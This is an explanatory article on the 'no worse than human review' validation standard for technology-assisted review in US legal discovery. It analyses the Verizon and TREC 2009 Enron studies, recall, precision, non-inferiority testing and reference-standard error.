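# No worse than human review: a validation standard for AI systems and its record in legal discovery

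## What does it mean to say an AI system is no worse than human review?

"No worse than human review" is a test for deciding whether software may take over a task from people. The software passes if it performs at least as well as they do, however well or badly that is. US lawyers began to rely on the test around 2010, when they started using software to sort the documents in large lawsuits. People now make similar comparisons for AI systems that read medical scans, moderate online posts or grade the output of other AI systems.

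The legal task is part of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents the other has asked for. The requesting party sends written requests, which are often broad. The producing party searches its own files and hands over what it finds, even though those documents may hurt its case. A document is responsive if it falls within a request.

For a long time the usual method was manual review, in which people, typically lawyers, read each document and code it as responsive or not. This is slow and expensive. When the US Department of Justice examined Verizon's purchase of the telecoms company MCI, 225 lawyers spent about four months reviewing 1.6 million documents, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document, according to *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2009).

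In technology-assisted review (TAR), also called predictive coding, software extends human judgments on some documents to the rest. *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) describes the usual steps. A person codes some examples, the program learns from them what separates responsive documents from the others, and it then labels or ranks the whole collection. In older versions, the program is trained once, and people generally check the documents it selects. In continuous active learning, which Grossman and Cormack developed and advocate, the program repeatedly presents the documents it ranks as most likely to be responsive, a reviewer codes them, and the program learns from the coding. The work stops when responsive documents have become scarce. People still make many of the decisions in TAR, but they read only the documents the software presents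 to them.

### Measuring a review

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 are responsive. Its prevalence, which lawyers call richness, is 10%. A review selects 1,200 documents, and 600 of those are responsive.

- Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds: 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60%.
- Precision is the share of the selected documents that are responsive: 600 ÷ 1,200 = 50%.
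- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 ÷ (0.60 + 0.50) = 0.545, or about 55%.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure. A party that handed over all 10,000 documents would have 100% recall and 10% precision. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but their harmonic mean, F1, is 18%.

Lawyers usually worry more about recall than precision. Low precision mostly wastes money, but a party that fails to produce documents may face court sanctions, including an instruction that the jury may assume the missing documents would have hurt that party.

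Some studies use a simpler measure, agreement, which is the share of documents that two reviews code the same way. It can mislead when prevalence is low. The review in the example misses 400 responsive documents and wrongly selects 600 others, so it codes 9,000 of the 10,000 documents correctly, or 90%. A review that selected nothing would also code 90% correctly. Roitblat and colleagues relied mainly on agreement, so they added measures that correct for chance.

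### The human baseline and the reference standard

The example assumed that somebody knows which 1,000 documents are responsive, but in a real case nobody does. Researchers have to choose a set of judgments to count as correct, and that set is the reference standard. The human baseline is the measured performance of the people with whom the software is compared. The two are easy to confuse because both usually come from lawyers coding documents.

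Roitblat and colleagues used the original coding of the Verizon documents by 225 lawyers as their reference standard. Two new teams of five reviewers then coded a random sample of 5,000 documents, and their scores against the original coding supplied the human baseline. The researchers scored two commercial systems against the same standard. They did not regard the original coding as the truth, because they thought human judgments varied too much for anyone to claim to know which documents were really responsive.

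Suppose two competent reviewers each pick 100 documents as responsive from the same collection. According to research that Grossman and Cormack summarize, the two sets will probably have no more than about 67 documents in common. If they share 67, each reviewer has 67% recall and 67% precision when measured against the other. Some of the documents they disagree on may not be responsive, so these figures don't show that either reviewer missed a third of the responsive documents. Grossman and Cormack therefore call bare recall and precision figures "essentially meaningless". They consider 70% recall, measured against an independent reviewer, to be at or near the most that manual review could achieve.

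An imperfect reference standard can still rank two methods. If one method scores higher than another against the coding of a competent and independent third reviewer, it is probably better, even though the reviewer's mistakes tend to lower both scores. But the ranking's reliability depends on the reviewer's independence, and software that has learned from the same people who supply the reference standard has an advantage. Roitblat and colleagues faced a version of this problem. One of their two systems had based its coding partly on the new teams' work, so they compared the systems with the original review and not directly with the new teams.

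"No worse than human review" is a relative standard, which a system passes by doing at least as well as a human baseline. An absolute standard sets a fixed level, such as 75% recall, whatever people achieve. A system can pass either standard and fail the other. If human recall is 50%, software with 55% recall passes only the relative standard. If human recall is 90%, software with 80% recall passes only the absolute one.

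In practice lawyers mix absolute and relative standards. *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review* (Schieneman and Gricks, 2013) describes a case in which the court accepted an absolute target of 75% recall. The argument for that target was a comparison with estimates published at the time, which put recall at roughly 60% for manual review and 20% for keyword search.

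### From current practice to reasonable software

Herbert Roitblat is a cognitive scientist; Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot are lawyers. Their study joined a measurement to a legal argument, which runs as follows:

1. The law requires a reasonable search for responsive documents, not a perfect one.
2. Manual review is a reasonable search.
3. The software does as well as manual review.
4. A method that does as well as a reasonable method is itself reasonable.
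5. So it is reasonable to use the software.

Only the third premise is purely empirical. The first, second and fourth are legal, although the second looks empirical.

The first premise is the best supported. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(g), the lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies "after a reasonable inquiry" that, among other things, the response is "neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome or expensive", considering the needs of the case, the amount in dispute and the importance of the issues. Rule 26(b)(1) likewise limits discovery to what is proportional to the needs of the case. Rule 26(g) does include the words "complete and correct" (*Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*), but they apply to disclosures, the basic information a party must provide without waiting for a request.

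Oot, Kershaw and Roitblat (2010) blurred this point in *Mandating Reasonableness in a Reasonable Inquiry*, their companion article for lawyers, by quoting "complete and correct" as if it also covered responses to requests. Schieneman and Gricks give the more widely accepted reading, that it does not. That reading helps the argument, because a duty of completeness would rule out every method known to miss responsive documents, and on any large collection every known method misses some.

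Roitblat and colleagues assumed the second premise without testing it. They took the view that trained reviewers do a reasonable job, though often at an unreasonable cost. This fairly described how courts treated manual review. Bauer (2018) recounts that before TAR hardly anyone measured the accuracy of lawyers' coding, and that courts accepted a lawyer's professional judgment that a review was complete unless someone showed otherwise. But supporting the premise as a claim about quality would take measurements of manual review and a court willing to call the results reasonable after seeing them.

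A study that compares software with people also exposes the people's errors, which creates some tension in using human review as the yardstick for reasonableness. Oot and colleagues themselves called old-fashioned document review "arguably ineffective". A defender of the argument could reply that low human scores partly reflect noise in the reference standard, and that the law expects no more of lawyers than a prudent lawyer could do. Oot and colleagues trace the second idea to an 1837 English case about a man whose badly stacked hay caught fire and destroyed his neighbor's property. His own poor judgment was no excuse, because the test was what a prudent person would have done. But the same test creates a problem for an argument from custom, because the fact that most lawyers follow a practice is only evidence that the practice is prudent, and that evidence can be wrong.

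The third premise requires comparing the software with people on documents and requests like those in the lawsuit. The result must also carry over from the system in the study to the one the producing party has bought, and from the study's operators to that party's staff. Specialists disagree about how much a general study can prove. Schieneman and Gricks wanted parties to measure the outcome of each review. Grossman and Cormack answered that under certain conditions a party could rely on scientific studies of the method instead. Roitblat, a co-author of the original comparison, favored measuring each review in *Daubert, Rule 26(g) and the eDiscovery Turkey*, because success in the laboratory may not predict success in a particular case.

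The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which gets the least attention. Roitblat and colleagues qualified it with the words "all other things being equal" and allowed that other factors might bear on legal reasonableness. OrcaTec, the company Roitblat co-founded, omitted that qualification from the short version in its blog post *Computer Assisted Document Categorization in eDiscovery* (2010), which says that any system that does as well as human review should count as reasonable too.

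Whether that follows depends on why courts accepted manual review. If they accepted it because it found enough documents, they should also accept software that finds as many. According to Bauer, though, courts were deferring to a lawyer's professional judgment, and nobody had measured how many documents the lawyers found. Equal recall does not obviously justify the same deference to software. The fourth premise therefore needs a legal rule that reasonableness depends on results, but Rule 26(g) refers to an inquiry, which involves conduct as well as results.

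### "No worse" as a statistical claim

Statisticians have a precise version of "no worse". A new method is non-inferior to an old one if it is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. With recall r and margin d, the claim to prove is:

r(system) > r(human) − d

Because the burden of proof is on whoever claims the system is no worse, the analyst starts by assuming that it is worse by d or more, and rejects this assumption only if the data rule it out. In practice, the analyst calculates a confidence interval for the difference in recall, which is the range of differences that fits the sample, and checks that the whole range lies above −d.

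Failing to find a difference is much easier than showing non-inferiority. If researchers test people and software on separate samples of 100 responsive documents each, and people find 60% while the software finds 55%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 19 percentage points worse to 9 points better. A conventional test reports no significant difference because the interval includes zero. But with a margin of 5 points, the result doesn't show non-inferiority, because the interval also includes much larger losses. If each sample instead contains 10,000 responsive documents, and people find 60% while the software finds 58%, the interval runs from 3.4 to 0.6 points worse. The software is then demonstrably worse than people but still passes the non-inferiority test, because the whole interval is within the 5-point margin.

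A small or noisy study makes a finding of "no significant difference" more likely and non-inferiority harder to prove. The literature on TAR does not always distinguish the two findings. Grossman and Cormack ask whether TAR should count as "close enough" if its accuracy "compares favorably with, or is indistinguishable from" that of manual review. Two methods can be indistinguishable because they perform alike or because the study was too small to detect a difference. Roitblat and colleagues did state a formal hypothesis, that a system would agree with the original review at least as often as two independent human reviewers agree with each other, but they set no non-inferiority margin.

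### What the slogan leaves open

To say that an AI system is no worse than human review, one must choose which humans to compare it with. A first-pass reviewer is a junior or contract lawyer who codes documents before anyone senior checks them. A subject-matter expert is the senior person whose view of responsiveness the team treats as authoritative. Few if any of the 225 lawyers in the Verizon review knew much about the business issues or the case strategy when they began, and Roitblat and colleagues thought fatigue and inattention were almost certain. Software that matches these reviewers may still perform much worse than the expert.

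"Current practice" is ambiguous as well. Grossman and Cormack point out that lawyers seldom read a whole collection except in the smallest cases. They first narrow it with keywords, date limits and the like. If that step keeps 70% of the responsive documents and the reviewers then find 60% of those, the process as a whole has a recall of 42%. Software with 50% recall on the full collection has higher recall than that process, but lower than the reviewers' 60% on the narrowed set. A comparison can also overstate the software's performance, when a party reports recall for the software's selection alone and ignores the documents excluded by keywords beforehand or rejected by human checkers afterwards.

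The choice of measure can decide the result. In the Verizon study, both systems beat both human teams on agreement, but neither matched the better team's recall. The choice of reference standard can decide the result too, particularly if the expert who trained the software also judges it.

The margin depends on how many lost documents a given saving is worth, which is a question of proportionality that no statistical method can settle. In the Verizon review, the company handed over 176,440 documents. If those were all the responsive documents, a margin of 5 percentage points would let software miss about 8,800 more of them than human reviewers would. Lawyers also disagree about whether there should be a margin at all. Oot and colleagues looked for alternatives "at least as good as" traditional review, while Schieneman and Gricks described the objective as a significantly better result than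 the alternatives at much lower cost. Software that only equaled manual review would fail this second test, because it requires superiority.

Finally, one party has to bear the burden of proof. Bauer notes that under manual review, a dissatisfied requesting party had to show that the production was inadequate before a court would order more. If the same presumption applies to software, the requesting party has to prove that the software did worse than people would have done; otherwise, the producing party has to prove that it did no worse. When the evidence is thin, the party with the burden will usually lose. The parties have had no outside authority to settle the matter, since Grossman and Cormack (2020) found that no recognized body set standards for TAR or certified particular tools. Generative AI has since come into use in document review, and a 2026 article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues,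 *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, treats it as TAR with a new classification engine. They find that Rule 26 still does not address how successful a search must be, and that the federal courts have not supplied a general measure either.

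## What did the studies that compared software with human reviewers find?

Two studies supplied much of the early evidence that software could sort documents as well as lawyers do. Roitblat and colleagues used the documents from the Verizon review. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) used emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In both studies, software did better than people on most measures, but how much better varied widely depending on the measure and the human reviewers.

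### Agreement on the Verizon documents

About two years after Verizon answered the Justice Department, Roitblat and colleagues drew their random sample of 5,000 documents. The two teams that recoded it worked for the same document-review company and knew the subject matter. Two e-discovery companies, one in California and one in Texas, volunteered to run their systems on the 1.8 million documents the researchers could extract from the database. Neither the teams nor the companies saw the original coding. The researchers flipped a coin to decide which system to call C and which D, because they didn't want the study to be a contest between vendors.

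The two software systems agreed with the original lawyers' review more often than the two new human teams did. System C agreed on 83.2% of the documents and System D on 83.6%, compared with 75.6% for Team A and 72.0% for Team B. The two human teams agreed with each other on only 70.3%.

But a reviewer who coded no documents as responsive would have scored even higher. The original lawyers had coded 488 of the 5,000 sampled documents as responsive, so this reviewer would have agreed with them on the other 4,512, or 90.2%.

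The new teams disagreed with the original review mainly because they selected more documents. The original lawyers selected about 10% of the sample, while Team A selected 24% and Team B 29%. About four-fifths of Team A's disagreements with the original review were over documents that only Team A had selected. The systems selected 16% and 17%, which would have raised their agreement with the original review even if they had been no better than the teams at recognizing responsive documents.

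The researchers' reply was to report measures that correct for chance. One of them, Cohen's kappa, takes account of how often two reviewers would agree if each selected the same number of documents as before, but at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The original review selected 9.76% of the sample and Team A selected 24.18%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.0976 × 0.2418 + 0.9024 × 0.7582 = 0.708. Observed agreement was 0.756, so kappa is (0.756 − 0.708) ÷ (1 − 0.708), or 0.16. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The reviewer who selects nothing gets 0, because chance accounts for all of that reviewer's agreement.

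The researchers also used d′, a measure from signal detection theory. It separates a reviewer's ability to tell responsive documents from others from the reviewer's general willingness to call documents responsive. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell them apart, and higher values are better. The published counts give these results:

| Coding compared with the original review | Share selected | Agreement | Kappa | d′ |
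|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing selected | 0% | 90.2% | 0 | n/a |
| Team A | 24.2% | 75.6% | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| Team B | 28.8% | 72.0% | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Teams A and B, disagreements settled | 19.1% | 79.8% | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| System C | 16.0% | 83.2% | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| System D | 16.9% | 83.6% | 0.29 | 1.19 |

The reply answers the objection about selecting nothing: both systems stay ahead of both teams after the correction, so their lead did not come only from selecting fewer documents. Still, every kappa in the table is low, which means that neither the systems nor the new teams agreed closely with the original review, although the systems agreed with it more.

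The fourth row shows the effect of some senior supervision. Oot, a co-author of the study and a senior litigator at Verizon, ruled on the 1,487 documents on which the teams disagreed. His rulings brought the teams' combined coding closer to the original, but both systems' coding was closer still.

The system that had learned partly from the teams' work, with Oot's corrections, had an advantage over both teams. Because of the coin flip, readers can't tell whether that system was C or D. But both systems beat the teams, so the one without the advantage did too.

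The result is less clear on the study's formal hypothesis, which uses the agreement between two human reviewers as the benchmark. If that benchmark is the agreement between Teams A and B, both systems easily exceed it on raw agreement. On kappa, the two teams' agreement with each other was 0.24, almost the same as System C's 0.25 with the original review.

Both systems fail on positive agreement, which is twice the number of documents that two reviews both select, divided by the sum of their two selections. This measure ignores documents that both reviews reject. The teams reached 44% with each other, while the systems reached 34% and 38% with the original review. The comparison disadvantages the systems, because the teams came from one company and both selected far more documents than the original lawyers had. Even so, the answer to the study's formal question depends on the measure and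 on which pair of human reviews is the benchmark.

Roitblat and colleagues concluded that the systems were at least as accurate as the new teams on every measure, which is true of the chance-corrected measures but not of recall. Their data support the narrower conclusion that, in one merger investigation, two commercial systems reproduced a large team's coding at least as well overall as the two small new teams of experienced reviewers did. The new teams selected many more documents than the large team, which suggests that they read the government's request more broadly. The study could not establish whose reading was right, so it could not show whether the large team had coded the documents correctly.

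### Five requests for Enron's emails

Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, used a more authoritative reference standard. Their data came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which research teams try their search methods on the same tasks. In the legal part of TREC 2009, teams searched 836,165 Enron emails and attachments for documents responsive to mock requests, which TREC calls topics.

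A senior lawyer, called the Topic Authority, decided what counted as responsive to each request. The lawyer answered the teams' questions and wrote guidelines for the human reviewers, who coded a sample of about 7,000 documents per topic. Teams could appeal any code they thought wrong, and the Topic Authority made the final ruling; codes that nobody appealed stood. TREC scored the teams against the resulting judgments.

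Grossman and Cormack realized that they could also use the same judgments to score the human reviewers. They compared the reviewers' first codes with the final ones and estimated the recall and precision the reviewers would have achieved on the whole collection. For technology-assisted review, they used the results of two teams, which together had completed five topics.

One team came from H5, a San Francisco company that wrote large numbers of very specific search queries and refined them by checking samples. The other team came from Waterloo, and Cormack ran its entry. Its members searched interactively for responsive documents and used what they found to train a program originally developed to filter spam. The program ranked the remaining documents, and a person read down the ranking, spending about three seconds on each document.

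Both teams therefore relied heavily on human judgment. They reviewed an average of 15,521 documents per topic, or 1.9% of the collection, and a person at Waterloo looked at every document the team submitted. The study compared people using software with people working without it. Waterloo's work took about 30 hours per topic. Roitblat and colleagues report that TREC's volunteer reviewers in 2008 read about 21.5 documents an hour from a different collection. At that pace, reading all the Enron documents once would take about 39,000 hours.

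In each pair of figures below, the technology-assisted result comes first and the manual result second.

| Topic | Team / manual reviewers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 201: "prepay" transactions | Waterloo / law students | 91.2% / 5.0% | 77.8% / 75.6% | 84.0% / 9.5% |
| 202: transactions under an accounting rule | Waterloo / law students | 88.4% / 26.7% | 67.3% / 79.9% | 76.4% / 40.0% |
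| 203: financial forecasts | Waterloo / professionals | 69.2% / 12.5% | 86.5% / 25.2% | 76.9% / 16.7% |
| 204: destruction or retention of documents | H5 / professionals | 84.4% / 25.5% | 76.2% / 36.9% | 80.1% / 30.2% |
| 207: football and gambling | Waterloo / professionals | 90.7% / 89.0% | 76.1% / 79.0% | 82.8% / 83.7% |
| Average | | 84.7% / 31.7% | 76.7% / 59.3% | 80.0% / 36.0% |

The differences in average precision and F1 were highly significant (P < 0.001), but the 17-percentage-point difference in average recall was not (P > 0.1), because the difference varied so much between topics. On Topic 203, Waterloo found 86.5% of the responsive documents, while the manual reviewers found 25.2%. On Topic 207, the two methods performed about equally on all three measures.

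Technology-assisted review's average recall advantage comes entirely from Topics 203 and 204. On the other three topics, manual review had higher average recall (78.2% against 73.7%), although none of those three differences was significant. If the five topics are treated as a random sample of possible requests, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the average difference in recall runs from about 22 percentage points worse for technology-assisted review to about 56 points better. That interval is too wide to establish non-inferiority in recall at any margin a court would probably accept.

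The precision results are much stronger, but the 5.0% figure on Topic 201 is a misleading measure of how the reviewers worked. The published numbers imply that about 2,500 documents in the collection were responsive. The reviewers would have found about 1,900 of them and wrongly selected about 36,000 others, which is only about 4% of the more than 830,000 non-responsive documents. When responsive documents are this rare, reviewers can correctly reject 96% of the non-responsive ones and still have very low precision.

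In a lawsuit, a second check of the 38,000 selected documents could remove many of the mistakes. Waterloo's method included a similar step, because people judged the documents that remained after the software narrowed the collection. Part of its advantage in precision may therefore come from using more than one stage of review.

The difficulty of the requests may explain the contrast between Topics 203 and 207. An email about fantasy football is easy to recognize, whereas a request about whether the company "had met, or could, would, or might meet" its forecasts leaves much more to interpretation. Lawyers from professional review companies coded both topics, so the contrast is not between students and professionals. But different reviewers may have worked on each topic, and five topics are too few to separate the effect of a request's difficulty from that of the quality of its reviewers.

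### How far the 2011 result extends

Eleven teams took part in TREC 2009. Grossman and Cormack analyzed the results of only two, and said they chose the two most likely to show that technology-assisted review could improve on manual review. They already knew that these teams had submitted the best results on the five topics.

To allow for this, they multiplied their P values by 11, a standard adjustment called the Bonferroni correction, and the main differences remained highly significant. The correction accounts for the possibility that the best of the eleven teams merely got lucky, but it doesn't make the best teams representative of the others, or of the software and staff that an ordinary producing party would use.

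Grossman and Cormack's favorable selection was legitimate for their stated purpose, which was to refute the belief that manual review is the best method. One good counterexample is enough to do that. Their title accordingly says that technology-assisted review "can be" more effective. Grossman's website likewise summarizes the article as rejecting the assumption that reading everything by hand is "necessarily the most reliable way" to conduct large-scale discovery.

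They went a little further in their conclusion, writing that technology-assisted review "can (and does)" produce more accurate results, although they added that not all such reviews are equal. A party that wants to justify its own software needs this stronger claim, but the study showed that two expert teams had achieved excellent results, not how often other users would.

Author involvement is another reason for caution. Cormack helped to produce four of the five technology-assisted results that he later analyzed. The fifth came from H5, where Hedin worked, and Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues wrote the official account of the exercise, *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*. None of this implies that anyone manipulated the scores, and Cormack's analysis used TREC's final judgments rather than its authors' own. But it makes replication by people without a stake in either method more valuable.

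The two sides also had different goals. TREC asked the teams to maximize F1, and Waterloo chose how many documents to submit with that in mind, while the manual reviewers coded documents one at a time. F1 therefore favors the teams, though that can hardly explain a gap as large as 80.0% to 36.0%. Grossman and Cormack noted that teams told to favor recall could have increased it by giving up some precision.

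The manual baseline was first-pass coding. The reviewers were mainly volunteer law students for two of the topics and lawyers at professional review companies for the other three. Grossman and Cormack wrote that the lawyers followed accepted practices for manual review on Topics 204 and 207, at least. For both groups, the comparison left out the usual next step, in which someone senior samples the work, finds misunderstandings and sends documents back for recoding. The Topic Authority corrected mistakes only on appeal, and those corrections counted against the reviewers' scores. The study is therefore better evidence about uncorrected reviewers than about well-supervised manual review.

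Some features of the exercise probably helped the manual reviewers, however. On Topic 202, their guidelines named the transactions and companies involved, which the teams had to discover for themselves. The sample the reviewers coded also contained a higher proportion of responsive documents than the full collection. Grossman and Cormack suspected that people reading hundreds of thousands of mostly irrelevant emails would have become bored and missed more responsive ones. The exercise didn't test this, but if they were right, the estimates for manual review are too generous.

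Like the Verizon study, this one did not set a non-inferiority margin in advance. That matters little for precision, because technology-assisted review scored so much higher. It matters more for recall, where technology-assisted review had the higher average but three of the five topics showed no significant difference.

### Webber's re-examination of the reviewers

An average can hide large differences among reviewers. William Webber, then an information retrieval researcher at the University of Melbourne, examined those differences in the TREC 2009 data in *Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review*. In a post quoted in *How accurate can manual review be?* (Durusau, 2011), Webber says that Grossman and Cormack's article inspired the paper.

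Webber presented it in July 2011 at an e-discovery workshop in Beijing, to an audience with good reason to be interested. The program published by SIGIR (2011), an international conference on information retrieval, lists Grossman among the workshop's organizers and Cormack and Roitblat on its program committee.

Webber found that on some topics, some human reviewers had higher recall and higher precision than the best technology-assisted team. The average gap remains, but the finding suggests that the quality of manual review varies with the reviewer and the material, so a typical score of 59.3% recall is an incomplete description of it.

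The lawyer and blogger Ralph Losey drew on Webber's paper to argue that the quality of the reviewers is crucial. OrcaTec's *On Some Selected Search Secrets* (2012) disputed this. Each reviewer typically coded a single batch of about 500 documents, and no two reviewers coded the same one, so a high score might reflect skill, an easy batch, a batch with many responsive documents, or luck. Picking the best reviewers afterwards and comparing them with a team's score on the whole collection almost guarantees that some people will look better than the software.

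This is a strong objection to treating the top scorers as proven experts. To identify real differences in skill, researchers would need several people to code the same batch, or the same people to code several batches. They would also need to score the software on exactly the documents each person had read. Without these checks, Webber's result shows that some reviewers scored highly, but not that a law firm could reliably hire people who would.

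OrcaTec also objected to the appeals. Before any appeal, the reviewers' own codes were the reference standard, so every reviewer began with perfect recall and precision. Each successful appeal by a team lowered the reviewer's score and raised the team's. The two scores were therefore not independent, so OrcaTec argued that an ordinary statistical comparison between them was invalid.

Appeals can have large effects. In TREC 2008, which used the same procedure, teams appealed 966 of 13,339 codes. Roitblat and colleagues report that the Topic Authority upheld about 80% of the appeals. On one topic, successful appeals raised the leading team's recall by 47%, to 62.4%.

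If this objection invalidates Webber's comparison, it also casts doubt on the comparison by Grossman and Cormack, which used the same scores. OrcaTec accepted something close to this when it wrote that the studies do not count against predictive coding, "nor do they speak in favor of it".

That goes too far as a verdict on the 2011 study. The rules gave reviewers the benefit of the doubt, because their codes counted as correct unless a team challenged them and a senior lawyer agreed. Grossman and Cormack found that the teams had overlooked a few reviewer errors, which would have made manual review look slightly better than it was. The procedure would probably not have produced a 61-point difference in recall on Topic 203 if the reviewers had been as good as Waterloo.

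The more serious worry is the Topic Authority's independence. The teams could consult this lawyer while they worked, and the same lawyer later ruled on their appeals, whereas the manual reviewers worked from written guidelines. All five technology-assisted results exceeded 65% recall and 65% precision, which the information retrieval researcher Ellen Voorhees had described as a practical upper limit because human judges agree with one another only to about that extent. A team could exceed that limit by learning the views of the person who will judge its results. A senior lawyer may want that from a review in a real case, but the comparison with manual reviewers is fair only if they have the same chance to ask questions.

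OrcaTec also argued that the best reviewers are the wrong baseline because parties don't normally use them. Parties usually hired inexpensive people for the first pass, and a relative standard requires the software only to match that practice. This position is consistent, but it makes "no worse than human review" less reassuring. Someone who hears the phrase may imagine careful lawyers, but the measured baseline was a group whose recall ranged from 25% to 80% depending on the topic.

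### A more expert reviewer

Cormack and Grossman later addressed part of this problem by studying an expert reviewer. In a 2017 paper, they examined 401,960 emails that Roger, a senior state records archivist, had originally reviewed. According to Grossman's *Selected publications*, a later blind adjudication suggested that technology-assisted review could have matched Roger's recall and improved on his precision while requiring him to read substantially fewer messages.

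This is better evidence against the suggestion that software beats only students and contract lawyers. The adjudication also allowed for the possibility that the software was right when it disagreed with Roger. But Roger was one person doing one task, and the result describes what the software could have achieved if an archive had entrusted the review to it.

More recent work on general search suggests that such comparisons become harder as software improves. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports a study in which two more people judged the results for every topic in a search test from TREC 2019. The judges often disagreed, but the ranking of the search systems stayed much the same whichever person's judgments the researchers used. When the researchers scored the judges as if they were search systems too, they could not meaningfully separate the best systems from the people. At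 that level, another person's judgments can't settle which is better, because the differences are no larger than the disagreements among the judges.

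## Did the comparison hide weak absolute performance?

Software can match human reviewers and still miss half of the responsive documents. Roitblat and colleagues published recall and precision alongside their agreement scores, and both were low for the teams and the systems. The middle columns of this table give those results, which treat the original lawyers' coding as correct. The last two columns instead use the two new teams' combined coding as the standard, after Oot had settled their disagreements.

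| Review | Recall (original coding) | Precision (original coding) | Recall (settled coding) | Precision (settled coding) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Team A | 48.8% | 19.7% | 77.1% | 60.9% |
| Team B | 53.9% | 18.3% | 83.6% | 55.5% |
| System C | 45.8% | 27.1% | n/a | n/a |
| System D | 52.7% | 29.5% | n/a | n/a |
| Original review | n/a | n/a | 22.6% | 44.3% |

In their 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack calculated the teams' scores against the settled coding. They left out the systems because one system had learned from that coding. (They give Team B's recall against the original coding as 52.9%, but the team found 263 of 488 documents, which is 53.9%.) The last row follows from the published counts.

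Both teams' recall on the same 5,000 documents was either about 50% or about 80%, depending on whose judgments counted as correct. The higher figures are inflated. Of the 955 responsive documents in the settled coding, 580 counted as responsive simply because both teams had selected them, so neither team's recall could have been below about 61%. Documents that both teams rejected counted as non-responsive, including 139 that the original lawyers had selected.

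The bottom row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that manual review is a reasonable search. The Justice Department accepted the original review, but that review's recall was only 22.6% when measured against the settled coding. The new teams read the request more broadly, which may explain much of the low recall, but the original review may also have missed many documents it should have found.

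### How errors in the reference standard change the scores

Roitblat and colleagues thought that inconsistency in the reference judgments was one reason for the low recall. An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 documents are responsive. The reference review finds 600 of them and wrongly adds 400 others, so its true recall and precision are both 60%. Researchers who don't know this treat all 1,000 of its selections as correct, and score three other reviews against them:

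- A perfect system selects exactly the 1,000 responsive documents. Only 600 of those are in the reference set, so its measured recall is 60%.
- A second human reviewer is as good as the first but makes independent mistakes. On average, the two share 360 correct selections (60% of 600) and about 18 wrong ones (400 × 400 ÷ 9,000). The second reviewer's measured recall is therefore about 38%.
- A system that copies all of the first reviewer's decisions has a measured recall of 100%, although its true recall is 60%.

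If software also scored 38%, the researchers could reasonably call it equal to the second reviewer, but they still wouldn't know how good either was. Suppose instead that 2,646 documents are responsive, and that each reviewer selects 1,000 of them at random and makes no wrong selections. The reviewers again share about 378 documents and the measured recall is again 38%, but the true recall is now also 38%.

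Shared mistakes instead inflate reviewers' scores. If reviewers follow a guideline that wrongly excludes a whole class of documents, they will agree about those documents and score well, even though they have all missed the class.

The problem is worst when responsive documents are rare. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) reports that on four topics in TREC 2009, the best submissions had an estimated recall below 20% in the draft results and about 80% in the final ones. The submissions had not changed, but the Topic Authority had ruled on the appeals. Webber and colleagues attributed the difference to reviewer bias, but Cormack and Grossman replied that ordinary error rates explain it equally well.

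Their point is easy to check with round numbers. Suppose 2,500 documents are responsive and 830,000 are not. Reviewers who select 70% of the responsive documents and only 0.5% of the others will select 1,750 correctly and 4,150 incorrectly. Measured against that coding, a perfect system would have a recall of about 30%.

Researchers disagree about why reviewers are inconsistent. Losey called this inconsistency the "fuzzy lens" problem in e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012). Grossman and Cormack attributed most of the disagreement among reviewers to human error, while Webber and two colleagues thought relevance judgments were inherently fuzzy. If the cause is mostly error, a review has a true recall that careful adjudication can estimate more closely. If the fuzziness is inherent, some documents have no correct code, and a single recall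 figure is more precise than the facts allow.

In workshop slides, NIST treats comparisons between systems as useful but absolute scores as not meaningful, because the scores change with the assessor. A good ranking therefore does not show that a method finds enough of the relevant documents.

### Voorhees's "practical upper bound"

People sometimes defend modest recall by citing Voorhees's "practical upper bound" of 65% recall at 65% precision. Her figure comes from TREC 4, an earlier round of the same exercise. According to Grossman and Cormack, for each of 49 search topics, the person who wrote the topic judged documents for relevance, and two other professionals then judged the same documents.

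For each pair of judges, Voorhees divided the number of documents that both selected by the number that at least one selected. This overlap was between 42% and 49%. Measured against the topic author's selections, the other two judges had recall of 53% and 62%, with precision of 81% and 82%. If two people each select 100 documents and 65 of them are the same, their overlap is 65 ÷ 135, or 48%. Voorhees therefore took 65% to be "the level at which humans agree with one another".

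This limits how well a typical person scores when someone independent judges their work. A system can exceed that limit in two ways.

A system can get a high score by being right more often than an individual person. In the example above, the perfect system scored 60% and a human reviewer scored 38%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) estimates that the majority vote of three experts might achieve about 75% recall and 75% precision against another expert's judgments. A system can also raise its score by learning the reference reviewer's habits. In the example, it can only exceed 60% recall by selecting some of that reviewer's 400 mistakes. A high score alone doesn't show how the system achieved it.

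Cormack and Grossman tested the first possibility by simulating TAR on the TREC 4 documents. One judge's decisions trained the software, a second judge settled conflicts between the first judge and the software, and the topic author's judgments were the reference standard. The combined method averaged 64% recall and 82% precision, while a single judge reading everything would have averaged 57% recall and 69% precision. The combined method required 23,662 judgments per topic, compared with 567,528 for reading the whole collection.

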